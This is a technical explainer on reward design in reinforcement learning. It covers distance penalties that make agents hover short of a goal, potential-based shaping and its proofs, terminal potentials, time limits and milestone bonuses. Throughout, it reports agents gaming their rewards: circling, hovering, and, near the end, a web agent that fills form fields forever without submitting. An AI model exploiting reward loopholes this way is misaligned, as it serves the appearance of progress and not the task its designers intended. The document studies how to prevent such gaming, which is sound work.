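The rate of 0.1 cancels out. Making the whole penalty steeper can get a robot past a risky last step, but it won't get the robot around a wall, because it multiplies the penalties for staying put and for taking the detour by the same factor. Raising γ does help, and at 0.999 the robot accepts detours of up to 223 steps.

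*Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Distance Gradient* (2020) describes an experiment in which an area close to the goal was at most 10 moves from the start, but the route to the goal took more than 80 moves and led away from that area. An agent penalized for its distance from the goal entered the area and stayed there for the rest of training. Staying may have been the better choice under this penalty. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, waiting near the goal is better than taking an 80-step detour if the agent's average distance from the goal during the detour is more than about 1.8 times its distance while waiting.

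Zhou and colleagues' tiers make this problem worse. When there are more than three tiers, their rule requires the penalty for one step in a tier to exceed the total penalty for staying in the next better tier forever. At γ = 0.9, each tier's penalty is therefore roughly ten times that of the next better tier. They call the resulting policy "ratchet-like" because the agent moves to better tiers as fast as it can and avoids falling back. If the tiers are based on straight-line distance to the goal, an agent behind a wall won't spend even one step in a worse tier to get around it. This behavior does no harm when the agent cannot lose its progress. For example, in one of their tasks, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and its tier was the number of flags it held.

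### Penalty-free zones and penalties that turn into bonuses

Designers sometimes set the penalty to zero within some distance of the goal, which may be larger than the success threshold. Suppose the robot gets no penalty within 0.5 of the dock but has to come within 0.1 to succeed. If the last step has no penalty and is certain to work, finishing and holding both return 0, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. Even a tiny penalty for using energy then makes holding better. With the 10% risk of a crash, the success bonus has to exceed 11.1 instead of 5.6 to make finishing better, because the robot is no longer penalized for waiting.

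A penalty can also become a bonus near the goal. Suppose the designer writes the reward as 0.1 × (1 − distance), which is negative far from the goal and positive close to it. At distance 0.5, the robot earns 0.05 per step, which is worth 5 if it stays forever. Without a success bonus, it will hover even if docking is perfectly safe. The inspection robot in *Sight Over Site* that stood still facing its target was in a similar situation.

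*SALSA-RL* (2025) deliberately uses the same elements to turn a simulated lunar landing into a hovering task. It removes the bonuses for touching down and landing safely, adds a penalty of 300 for touching the ground, and gives the lander 0.2 for every step it stays up. At γ = 0.99, that survival bonus would add up to 20 in the long run. This is less than the original landing bonus of 100, so the survival bonus would not have been enough by itself.

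### Choosing a remedy

The table shows the smallest floor and the smallest success bonus that make the robot finish in the examples above and in a version of the wall example with a 100-step detour. All figures are for γ = 0.99.

| Situation | Total cost of holding | Expected cost of finishing | Floor must exceed | Bonus must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky last step, holding at 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 0.10 | 5.6 |
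| Risky last step, penalty-free zone | 0 | 10 | 0.10 | 11.1 |
| Wall, detour of 30 steps | 10 | 13.0 | 0.13 | 4.1 |
| Wall, detour of 100 steps | 10 | 31.7 | 0.32 | 59 |

The floor is more robust than the bonus. The longer detour requires a floor about two and a half times as high as the shorter one does, but a bonus more than fourteen times as large, because the robot receives the bonus only after the detour and discounts it for the delay. If the floor is at least as high as the penalty along the detour, the robot will accept a detour of any length.

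However, a minimum penalty removes the guidance near the goal. With a minimum of 0.2, the penalty is the same everywhere within distance 2 of the dock. Adding a constant to the graded penalty avoids this, and the constant can be smaller than the minimum. The agent breaks even on the risky last step with an extra 0.05 per step, and on the 30-step detour with about 0.04. The total penalty must still be small enough that the agent doesn't prefer to crash, and with a graded penalty this limit matters most far from the goal.

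At each step, Hao's simulated arm loses a constant 0.05 in addition to its distance from the target. It gets a bonus of 5 for coming within 3 cm of the target, which ends the episode. Just outside that radius, the total penalty for holding still forever would be 3 without the constant and 8 with it, though the actual totals are lower because episodes last at most 100 steps. Hao included the bonus partly to offset the added penalties from detours around two pillars, but arms trained without it did as well. They reached the target without a collision in 95.3% of tests with the original pillars, compared with 94.3% for the full reward. This is a mild test, because the last step was safe and the arm could pass through a pillar for a penalty of only 0.2 per step.

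If waiting earns a reward, a bonus that shrinks over time can replace a constant one. In *Vision-Based Agile Landing on Turbulent Waters*, Angelis, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained a drone to land on a platform that moves with the waves. Their reward includes up to 0.02 per step for keeping the camera pointed at the platform, which a hovering drone can collect. To encourage the drone to land efficiently instead of hovering, they scale the landing reward by the time left in the episode. For example, a bonus of 60 that falls evenly to zero over 100 steps loses 0.6 with every step of delay, which is more than a waiting reward of 0.5 per step, even without discounting. But the penalty for a crash doesn't shrink with the bonus. If the risk of crashing lowers the expected reward for landing by 5, the drone in this example will land only while more than 50 steps remain, because landing gains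 just 0.1 over waiting for each remaining step.

Angelis and colleagues also reduce the risk of the last step. A landing counts only if the drone is within 1 m horizontally of the platform's centre and, relative to the platform, is tilted less than 10° and moving at less than 1.5 m/s. If the drone touches the platform gently without meeting these conditions, the episode continues and it can try again. Only a hard impact or straying more than 10 m away counts as a failure.

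The most direct way to fix a penalty-free zone is to make it match the success threshold, so that the penalty stops only when the episode ends. This removes the tie between holding and finishing, but the penalty at the edge can still be too small to justify a risky last step. Another option is to widen the success threshold to 0.5, so that the robot finishes where it used to hover, but this is acceptable only if being near the dock is good enough. In the wall example, a threshold of 1 would count a robot on the wrong side of the wall as successful.

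### Agents that stop short although finishing is better

So far, the robot has hovered because hovering has the highest return. Even when finishing has the highest return, an agent can hover because it has not learned that finishing is better.

An agent can stop short because differences in reward near the goal become too small to learn from. Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, trained a simulated car to keep a set distance behind another car, using either a penalty that grows with the square of the error or one that grows with its absolute value. The trained car stayed 0.27 m from the correct position with the squared penalty and 0.003 m with the absolute one. They also computed the best possible policy for each penalty, and it removes the error almost completely in both cases, so the 0.27 m error was a failure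 of learning.

In their experiment, the squared penalty gave the agent little reason to correct a small error. An error of 0.27 m throughout a 600-step run would add about 0.065 to a squared penalty totaling roughly 9, but 3.6 to an absolute penalty totaling about 20. However, the absolute penalty made the car's acceleration change more abruptly. Adding a term for accumulated error to the squared penalty reduced the error to less than 0.01 m without these jolts. Wang, Zheng and Lin write that Engel and Babuška also found larger lasting errors with squared penalties in *On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control*.

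This comparison is close to a controlled test of shrinking penalties, but the car's task has no terminal state, so the car never has to choose between finishing and waiting. No published experiment seems to have counted how many agents stop short when the only thing varied is how fast a penalty shrinks near a goal that ends the episode.

In a grid world of four connected rooms, Zhou and colleagues found that agents learned fastest with five tiers, and each increase beyond that slowed learning. They had scaled all penalties to lie between −1 and 0, which left the penalties in the better tiers between a millionth and a million-billionth in size. They suspect that the agent could no longer tell these tiers apart. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) describes a simulated walking robot whose learned estimate of the reward was high across most of the room containing the goal, with no clear peak at the goal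 itself. In one episode, the robot came within a few metres of the goal, doubled back and ran out of time.

The other main cause is that the agent learns to stop near the goal before it has ever reached it. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Keeping Your Distance*, using a reward that makes finishing optimal by design. In most of their experiments, the agent gets a single reward at the end of the episode, without discounting. The reward is 1 if the agent reached the goal, and otherwise minus its final distance from the goal. A detour doesn't lower this reward, so reaching the goal always has the highest return.

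Agents trained with this reward still got stuck. In a two-dimensional maze, they kept going to a corridor at the top and did not reach the goal in any of five training runs. Early attempts at the correct route end far from the goal and score worse than attempts that end in the corridor, so training makes them rarer. The same thing happened to a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze. In a third task, which needed no detour, the agent had to switch squares on a grid on or off to copy a pattern. Its first random switches mostly made the match worse, so it learned never to switch anything.

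Trott and colleagues' solution, called Sibling Rivalry, runs the agent twice from the same start towards the same goal. For each attempt, the place where the other one ended becomes an "anti-goal" to avoid. An attempt that reaches the goal still gets 1. Any other attempt gets its distance from the anti-goal minus its distance from the goal, capped at 0.

Suppose both attempts end at the same spot behind a wall, at distance 1 from the goal, so each gets −1. If one instead ends partway along the detour, 5 from the goal and 5 from the other attempt, it gets 0. With the plain distance reward it would have got −5, so training would have discouraged the detour. The method also trains on the closer attempt only if it reached the goal or the two attempts ended within a set distance of each other, which keeps the agent from learning to stop behind the wall. Once both attempts reliably reach the goal,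 the only reward left is the 1 for reaching it.

With this change, the agent reached the goal in all five runs in the maze and also learned the other two tasks. In the maze, though, success depended on the set distance. If it was too large, the agent went back to the top corridor, and if it was too small, the agent kept exploring and made slow progress. The range of settings that worked narrowed as the straight-line distance became more misleading.

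In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues, 2020), an agent on a small grid had to pick up an axe and then catch a deer. It got 100 for completing the task and 1 for picking up an object, and lost 0.01 per step for each unit of distance to the next subgoal. One trained agent walked to the axe and then to the deer without interacting with either. The paper attributes this to a reward that favours being close to things. But on an eight-by-eight grid, the distance penalty is at most about 0.14 per step, which is tiny compared with the 100 for completing the task. Stopping short was very unlikely to be the optimal policy, so the agent had probably failed to learn what picking up the axe leads to.

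In a version of the environment with walls, agents with the distance penalty got stuck in corners when they learned in one continuous run. They covered more of the grid when the experimenters returned them to a starting position between attempts. In another task, agents rewarded only for completing it also ended up in corners during continuous runs, so the distance penalty was not the only cause.

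## Rewarding progress through a potential function

A graded penalty depends on where the agent is, so the agent can reduce its losses by finding a good place to wait. Potential-based shaping depends on how the agent's situation changes from one step to the next. The designer assigns each state a potential Φ, a number that is higher for more promising states, and adds the following shaping reward to the task reward at every step:

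F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

For the charging robot, the potential could be minus the distance to the dock. At γ = 0.99, a move from distance 3 to distance 2 then earns 0.99 × (−2) + 3 = 1.02, and the move back earns 0.99 × (−3) + 2 = −0.97. Like a graded penalty, this guides the robot on every move.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a shaping reward of this form never changes which policies are optimal, whatever potentials the designer chooses, though a misleading potential can slow learning. The guarantee depends on how the designer treats the last step of an episode, and designers often make mistakes there.

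### Moving away costs what moving closer earned

In Klassen's row of four states, a bonus of 3 for each forward move let the agent keep gaining reward by stepping forward and back forever. Klassen fixes this by giving the states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. The example has no discounting, so the shaping reward for each move is the difference in potential between the two states. After the penalty of 1 per move, a forward move still earns +2, but a backward move now earns −4 because the agent loses the 3 it gained by moving forward. A step forward and a step back give a total reward of −2, the same as without the bonus.

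| Route to the goal | Task reward only | Bonus for forward moves | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One loop first | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Fifty loops first | −3 | 156 | 6 |

Each entry in the last column is 9 more than the entry in the first, so the ranking of the routes is the same. (The 9 appears because Klassen gives the goal a potential of 9 too.)

The reward for the bicycle that rode in circles had no such deduction for moving away. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, calculate how much an agent can gain when a designer rewards increases in potential and ignores decreases. Around any closed loop, the bonuses add up to half the total change in potential, counting both rises and falls. In their nine-by-nine grid world, an agent that shuttles between two neighbouring squares needs six actions per loop,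 including turns, and collects a discounted total of about 2. Going straight to the goal earns at most 1 for the task and about 1 in bonuses, so shuttling can earn about as much as finishing. None of the 20 agents they trained with this bonus learned to reach the goal.

With discounting, potential-based rewards around a loop do not add up to exactly zero. Suppose the robot is at distance 10, with a potential of −10, and spends two steps leaving and coming back. This earns it (1 − 0.99²) × 10, or about 0.2. The rest of the trip to the dock then earns 9.8 instead of 10 because it starts two steps later, so the total is 10 either way. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, corrects the common statement that a loop generates no shaping reward. Both single steps and the whole loop can earn some, but the agent cannot raise its return by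 looping.

### Two derivations of the theorem

The shorter proof adds up the shaping rewards over an episode. If the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts that. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because everything in the middle cancels. After T steps, the only terms left are

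γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. The shaping rewards then add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The agent cannot influence where it starts, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

This argument applies to bad policies as well as optimal ones. If a policy returns 5 less than the best policy before shaping is added, it still returns 5 less afterward. The cancellation happens along every possible sequence of states, so it doesn't matter what the agent can observe. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use this to extend the result to agents that see only a small area around them.

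The other proof uses the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the values of the actions that can follow it. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Then

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where R is the task reward, s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the average add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again:

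Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

The subtracted Φ(s′) can go inside the maximum because it is the same for every next action. The first three terms in the average, R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), are the task reward plus the shaping reward. So Q − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task. For bounded rewards and γ below 1, that equation has only one solution, so Q − Φ gives the action values in the shaped task.

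In each state, shaping therefore subtracts the same number, the state's potential, from the value of every action. If docking is worth 20 and retreating is worth 15 in a state with a potential of 9, the shaped values are 11 and 6, and docking is still better by 5.

The equation also implies that an ideal potential sets Φ(s) to the highest return the agent can expect from s. The best action in every state then has a shaped value of 0 and all worse actions have negative values, so the agent can recognize a good action from its immediate expected reward. A designer who knew these returns would not need to train an agent, but Klassen suggests that an approximation of them can make a good potential.

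### What the necessity result means

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a shaping reward depends on the state, the action and the next state but does not come from a potential, there are tasks in which it makes a suboptimal policy look best. A designer who knows nothing about the environment or the task reward therefore has no other form that is certain to be safe. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also safe, but it provides no guidance.)

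Despite the converse, shaping rewards that are not potential-based can be harmless in some tasks. Raising the bonus for docking, for example, is not potential-based, but in an empty corridor the robot drives straight to the dock whether the bonus is 60 or 1,000. In the earlier example where the robot could save ten steps by scraping along a wall, the same change altered the best route. The designer therefore has to check whether a bonus is harmless in the task at hand. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. This set includes more than the potential-based changes, but identifying it requires knowing the task.

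A designer may also want to change the optimal policy. If hovering near the goal is optimal under the task reward, it will remain optimal under any shaping reward that is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

### Hovering with a potential

Suppose the robot is at distance 1 from the dock, with γ = 0.99, and can either wait or finish with its next move. Two natural choices of potential are 10 − d and −d, where d is the distance to the dock. Away from the dock, they differ only by a constant, and both are set to 0 at the dock.

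| Potential | Value at distance 1 | Shaping reward per step of waiting | Total for waiting for ever | Shaping reward for finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − distance | 9 | 0.99 × 9 − 9 = −0.09 | −9 | 0 − 9 = −9 |
| −distance | −1 | 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The shaping reward totals −9 under the first potential and 1 under the second, whether the agent finishes at once, waits forever, or waits for a while and then finishes. Waiting looks like it carries a step penalty under the first potential and earns a reward under the second, but neither potential changes how waiting compares with finishing under the task reward.

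Suppose the robot's earlier rewards, 0.5 for each step beside the dock and 20 for docking, are both part of the task reward. Without a potential, waiting forever is worth 50 and docking is worth 20. The potential 10 − distance lowers these values to 41 and 11, and −distance raises them to 51 and 21, so waiting is still worth 30 more than docking. The step penalty of 0.6 made docking worth 29.4 more than waiting, and adding either potential to the penalty leaves that difference unchanged. A potential can guide the robot to the dock, but the designer may still need the penalty to make it dock.

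Shaping also leaves the robot's choice unchanged when one docking attempt in four ends in a crash, making an attempt worth −10 and waiting worth 0. With a potential of 9 beside the dock, both values fall by 9, to −19 and −9, so the robot still waits. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the incentive to end an episode at the goal has to come from the task reward, because potential-based shaping cannot create it.

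Suppose the dock has a potential of 0 and every other state has a potential of 60. At γ = 0.99, each ordinary step then gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 60 − 60 = −0.6, the same as a step penalty of 0.6. The step into the dock gives −60, which equals the discounted total of the penalties the robot would have received by waiting forever. A step penalty makes an agent finish because the penalties stop when it arrives. Potential-based shaping applies all the remaining penalties on arrival, so it gives the robot nothing to gain by finishing early.

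If the designer added the 0.5 per step only as guidance, they can fix the problem by replacing it with a potential. Suppose the state beside the dock has a potential of 0.5 and all other states have 0. The robot earns 0.495 when it arrives there, loses 0.005 for each step it stays, and loses 0.5 when it docks or retreats. With a reward of 20 for docking, finishing from that state is worth 19.5 and waiting there forever is worth −0.5.

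Potentials also avoid a problem that graded penalties can cause, where the robot stayed behind a wall at distance 1 because the only way to the dock was a 30-step detour. With the potential −distance, the shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the robot waits or takes the detour. If docking is worth 20 and happens on the thirtieth step, the detour returns about 15.9 in total and waiting returns 1. Waiting is therefore no longer the best policy, though an agent may still get stuck behind the wall during training.

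Training logs often show undiscounted totals, so the small reward for waiting under a negative potential can mislead someone reading them. Over 1,000 steps, the robot that waits at distance 1 collects an undiscounted 10 in shaping rewards, compared with 1 for docking. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the shaping reward into the change in potential, Φ(next) − Φ(current), and a remainder of (γ − 1)Φ(next). When the potential is negative, the remainder is a small bonus on every step, and it is larger further from the goal. In their grid world, the bonus totals about 3.2 for an agent that stays at its starting distance from the goal for all 324 steps of an episode, and about 0.1 for an agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps. Adding a constant to the potential can turn the bonus into a penalty. Neither the bonus nor the penalty changes the best policy, though the constant can affect how an agent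 learns.

### What is left over when an episode ends

The telescoping proof removed the term γᵀΦ(s_T) by letting the episode run for ever. Real training episodes stop. If an episode ends after N steps in the state s_N, its return with shaping is

task return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) derived this formula and showed why the middle term is a problem. The agent can't change its starting state, but its actions determine where and when the episode ends. A non-zero potential in the final state therefore acts as an extra reward for ending there.

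In his example, the agent chooses between two goals, each one step away. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The starting state has a potential of 0, so the shaped returns are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. The wrong goal has the higher shaped return when γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.101. At γ = 0.99, the agent gets 990 for the wrong goal and 109.9 for the right one.

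Grześ fixes this by setting the potential of the final state to zero. This removes the leftover term, so the two goals are worth 0 and 100 again. A state that ends some episodes but not others needs a potential of zero only when an episode ends there.

Grześ had earlier suggested cancelling the shaping reward on the last step, but this does not work. Suppose the agent has to pass through one more state before each goal, and these two states have potentials of 1,000 and 10. At γ = 0.99, the agent gains 990 or 9.9 by entering them. If the last step has no shaping reward, the agent keeps this gain. If the final potential is zero, the agent loses 1,000 or 10 on the last step, which after discounting exactly cancels the gain.

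A designer who uses a formula such as 10 − distance can easily forget to set the potential to zero where the episode ends. The dock then has a potential of 10, so a robot at distance 1 receives 0.99 × 10 − 9 = 0.9 for docking instead of −9, which amounts to a hidden success bonus of 9.9. The designer may be happy with that bonus. But if a crash also ends the episode and the robot crashes at distance 1, where the potential is 9, it loses only 0.09 in shaping reward. If the task penalty for a crash is 5, the total return for crashing is −5.09, compared with −9 for waiting there forever. Crashing is now better than waiting, although without shaping the returns would be −5 for crashing and 0 for waiting.

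The leftover term is harmless if it is the same for every policy. It is the same in Klassen's example, which has one goal, uses no discounting, and assumes that every episode reaches the goal, so he could give the goal a potential of 9.

With several agents, the potential left over at the end of an episode can disrupt cooperation. Grześ describes a game in which two agents make two moves and end up in a state worth 10, −10 or 9 to both. A plan that leads to −10 is normally unstable, because the first agent can do better by changing its opening move. But if the −10 state has a large enough final potential, neither agent gains by deviating from that plan, so it becomes stable.

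Setting the final potential to zero can initially encourage an agent to crash when the other potentials are negative. With the potential −distance, a robot that crashes at a distance of 5 from the dock gets a shaping reward of +5 on that step, while a step towards the dock gets only 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04. The shaping rewards add up to the same total however the episode ends, so they never make crashing the best policy, but an untrained agent sees a large immediate reward for it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted this effect, and their agents died in lava more often early in training with shaping than without it.

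### Time limits and true endings

Most training episodes have a time limit, which can end an episode in any state. If the program leaves the last potential as it is, the agent keeps γᵀΦ(s_T) as a reward for being in a promising state when time runs out.

Suppose the limit is 100 steps, docking is worth 1, and the potential is 10 − distance everywhere except at the dock, where the designer has correctly set it to 0. A robot that hovers at distance 1 until the limit keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 9, or about 3.3, from the potential. A robot that docks gets 1 and keeps nothing from the potential. Hovering therefore scores about 2.3 more, even though it earns no task reward.

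| Time limit in steps | Leftover for hovering, γ = 0.99 | Leftover for hovering, γ = 0.999 | Leftover for hovering, no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 9 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 3.3 | 9 |

A long time limit makes the discounted potential left over at the end of an episode negligible at γ = 0.99, but not at 0.999. With the potential −distance, this leftover is negative, so it discourages the robot from running out of time. With a limit of 100 steps and γ = 0.99, the penalty is about 0.37 if the robot ends at distance 1 from the goal and 3.7 if it ends at distance 10.

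*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that every practical algorithm faces this bias, because none can run an infinitely long episode. Designers sometimes accept the bias, as in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), which keeps non-zero potentials at the end of episodes and relies on the rest of its training procedure to recover the optimal policy.

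The right correction depends on why the time limit exists. Pardo and colleagues distinguish tasks that end at the limit from tasks that could continue, but that the experimenter stops to give the agent a fresh start. If the robot's battery lasts 100 steps, the limit is part of the task, so the agent should be able to observe how much time remains, and rewards it could have received later don't count. If the experimenter instead moves the robot back to the start every 100 steps so that it sees more of the corridor, the agent should learn as if the episode had continued.

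To do this, Pardo and colleagues use bootstrapping, in which an algorithm updates the value of a state by adding the reward just received to γ times the estimated value of the next state. Many algorithms do this, and at a true ending they set the next state's value to zero because no rewards follow. Pardo and colleagues keep the agent's estimate when only the time limit has stopped the episode.

A small grid world illustrates how an agent's treatment of a time limit affects what it learns. One goal is worth 50 and another is worth 20. Each move costs 1, standing still costs nothing, and the limit is three steps. An agent that treats the limit as a true ending but can't observe the time always heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't get there in time. An agent that observes the time goes to the nearest goal if it can reach it and otherwise stays put. An agent that bootstraps at the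 limit learns to go for the more rewarding goal, which is the correct behavior if the limit is used only for training.

The potential at a cut-off has to match the choice of whether to bootstrap. With shaping, the agent's estimate for the last state is the unshaped value V(s_T) minus the potential Φ(s_T). If the program keeps the potential and bootstraps, the update contains γΦ(s_T) from the shaping reward and −γΦ(s_T) from the estimate, which cancel. If it sets the potential to zero and doesn't bootstrap, neither term appears. If it keeps the potential without bootstrapping, or bootstraps with the potential set to zero, one term remains and distorts the update.

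| Potential at the cut-off | Bootstrapping at the cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | No | Correct if the limit is part of the task |
| Unchanged | Yes | Correct if the limit exists only for training |
| Unchanged | No | Extra reward of γΦ(s_T) for the state in which time runs out |
| Zero | Yes | Extra deduction of γΦ(s_T) for that state |

Grześ sets the potential to zero at time limits as well as at true endings, as do Müller and Kudenko. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set it to zero only when the agent reaches the goal or dies. Both rules can be correct, depending on whether the algorithm counts what would have happened after the time limit.

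Correctly setting the final potential to zero can still disrupt training if the agent doesn't observe the time. Müller and Kudenko trained agents in a grid world with a penalty of 1 per step and a limit of 250 steps. To suit the agents' initial value estimates, they subtracted a large constant from every potential except the final one. When time ran out, the jump from a strongly negative potential to zero gave the agent a large positive reward. Some agents then kept returning to the ordinary square where an earlier episode had timed out, and never learned to reach the goal during training.

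### Leaving out the discount factor

Many designers reward progress with the difference Φ(next) − Φ(current), for example by giving the agent a reward equal to the distance it has just covered towards the goal. This formula is correct only if the agent does not discount later rewards.

Suppose two neighbouring states have potentials 0 and 1, and the shaping reward is the plain difference in potential. Stepping up gives +1 and stepping back gives −1, but the −1 comes a step later, so at γ = 0.99 it counts as only −0.99. Each loop therefore gains 0.01, and looping forever is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99²), or about 0.5. With the correct formula, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), stepping up gives 0.99 and stepping back gives −1, which is discounted to −0.99, so the loop gains nothing.

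The same omission has a larger effect than the 0.01 profit when the agent waits. The plain difference equals the correct shaping reward plus (1 − γ)Φ(next), so the agent gets an extra (1 − γ)Φ for each step it stays in a state. If it stays forever, these extra rewards add up to a discounted total of Φ.

Without γ, waiting at distance 1 with the potential 10 − distance earns 0 per step instead of −0.09. If the dock has a potential of zero, docking still earns a shaping reward of −9, so the robot docks only if the task reward for docking is above 9. Following Grześ's remedy of setting the dock's potential to zero while leaving out γ creates a reason to hover that is in neither the task reward nor the correct shaping.

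With the potential −distance, the extra term is a graded penalty of −(1 − γ) times the distance. Rewarding a robot for the distance it covers is therefore the same as using correct potential-based shaping plus a penalty of 0.01 per step for each unit of distance from the dock. This penalty encourages the robot to finish when the way is clear, but it can bring back the problem of the wall. If the robot can either stay at distance 1 or take a 100-step detour at an average distance of 5, it takes the detour only if docking is worth more than about 5.9. With the correct formula, any positive reward for docking is enough.

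A related mistake is to include γ but use the wrong value. Suppose the designer writes 0.99 into the shaping reward and later raises the agent's discount factor to 0.999. With a potential of 9, the shaping reward for waiting is still −0.09 per step, but the total for waiting forever is now −90 instead of −9. The shaping reward for finishing is still −9. The robot now has a strong incentive to end the episode, and if a crash also ends it, the robot may have a reason to crash.

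Reward code written by language models can have the same defect. Wang and colleagues note that the rewards their model generated omit the discount correction and sometimes contain other components, such as penalties for making no progress. They therefore do not claim that these rewards are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potentials as the agent learns, for instance because better estimates of the distance to the goal become available. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time. The shaping reward becomes

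γΦ(next state, at the time of arrival) − Φ(current state, at the time the agent arrived there).

The sum telescopes as before, because the agent gives up the same potential it received when it entered the state. Suppose the robot arrives beside the dock when the potential there is 9, and the designer then raises it to 12. If the robot stays for a step, it gets 0.99 × 12 − 9 = 2.88. After that, it gets −0.12 for each further step of waiting and −12 for docking. Its discounted total after arrival is still −9, whether it docks immediately, waits first or never docks.

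A program breaks this balance if it uses the latest potential for both terms. Suppose the potential beside the dock alternates between 12 and 9 on a schedule, and is always 0 one square further back. If the robot enters when the potential is 12 and leaves when it is 9, the program adds 12 and subtracts only 9, so the robot can gain almost 3 on every visit. An agent that observes the schedule can learn to time its visits this way.

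Bahrpeyma describes a similar mistake in algorithms that store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. If a program recomputes the next state's potential with a newer version of the potential function but keeps the stored potential of the current state, the terms no longer cancel. The original theorem for fixed potentials still applies if the program recomputes both with the same new version. However, each new version slightly changes the values the agent has to learn, and the theorem does not cover how well the agent adapts to those changes.

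The guarantee for changing potentials also requires the potentials to stay bounded if the task continues forever, or to be zero at the end if it does not. Bahrpeyma argues that if the potential depends on something besides the state and the time, such as the agent's current estimates, the guarantee applies to a larger problem that includes those estimates, so the original task is not guaranteed to keep its optimal policies. This is a stricter reading than that of some recent work. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) revises its potentials throughout training and cites Devlin and Kudenko's result to justify doing so without biasing the agent towards worse policies.

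### Rewards that depend on history

Some extra rewards depend on what the agent has done before, so a designer can't write them as a difference between the potentials of two states. A common example is an exploration bonus, also called intrinsic motivation, which is larger in states that the agent has seldom visited or where it is bad at predicting what happens next. An agent can keep collecting these bonuses instead of finishing its task. In a maze with a screen that shows random images, for example, an agent rewarded for surprise may stay and watch because it can never predict the next image.

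Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, developed ways to convert such bonuses into a form that preserves the optimal policies of tasks that end. In the more general method, the agent receives each bonus when it earns it, and the program later takes the same amount back with interest. If F_i is the bonus at step i, the agent's extra reward at step t is

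F_t − Σ γ^(i−t) F_i m(t, i), summed over all steps i up to t.

The number m(t, i), between 0 and 1, is the share of the bonus from step i that the program takes back at step t. For each bonus, the shares must add up to 1 by the end of the episode. The factor γ^(i−t) increases the deduction to offset the discounting between steps i and t. If the agent gets a bonus of 1 and the program takes it all back seven steps later, the deduction at γ = 0.99 is 1/0.99⁷, or about 1.07. After discounting, this equals the original bonus, so the two cancel in the agent's return.

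For the robot that earns 0.5 per step beside the dock, this conversion removes the incentive to hover as long as the episode ends. However, the timing of the deductions affects learning. Suppose the robot waits for 100 steps and the program takes everything back when the robot docks on the next step. The robot has collected 50, but the deduction is about 87. The optimal policy doesn't change, but an agent that is still learning sees a large penalty for docking, which grows the longer it waits. Taking back each bonus soon after the agent receives it keeps the deductions small. If the program takes the bonuses back only at the end, it must also treat a time limit as an end, or the agent can keep them by never docking.

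The method also requires that no bonus depend on later actions. Forbes and colleagues say this excludes most rewards for "empowerment", which measure how much the agent's actions influence its future states. They tested their conversions on the DoorKey grid world and on a task where the agent walks along a cliff. The converted bonuses kept agents from settling on a suboptimal policy and sometimes sped up training.

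Their proof also shows why this method needs no separate treatment of time limits. The agent's return is unaffected if the bonuses and deductions in each episode cancel before the next one starts, whatever the bonus depends on. Bahrpeyma describes a later method from the same group that requires neither this cancellation nor episodes that end. It uses the agent's value estimates to adjust the extra reward at every step, so that actions worse for the task also look worse with the bonus. The guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy.

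## Paying for each milestone only once

A potential must assign a number to every state, and many tasks have no obvious way to do this. A designer may know only that picking up a key is progress, or may have a distance measure that is misleading whenever a wall is in the way. The common alternative is to keep the simple reward and limit how often the agent can earn it. Without a limit, an agent can farm even a sensible milestone. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a web agent that earned a reward for each step and filled in form fields forever without submitting the form. A limit doesn't provide the guarantee that a potential does, but it stops the agent from collecting endless reward by circling or hovering.

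### One reward per place

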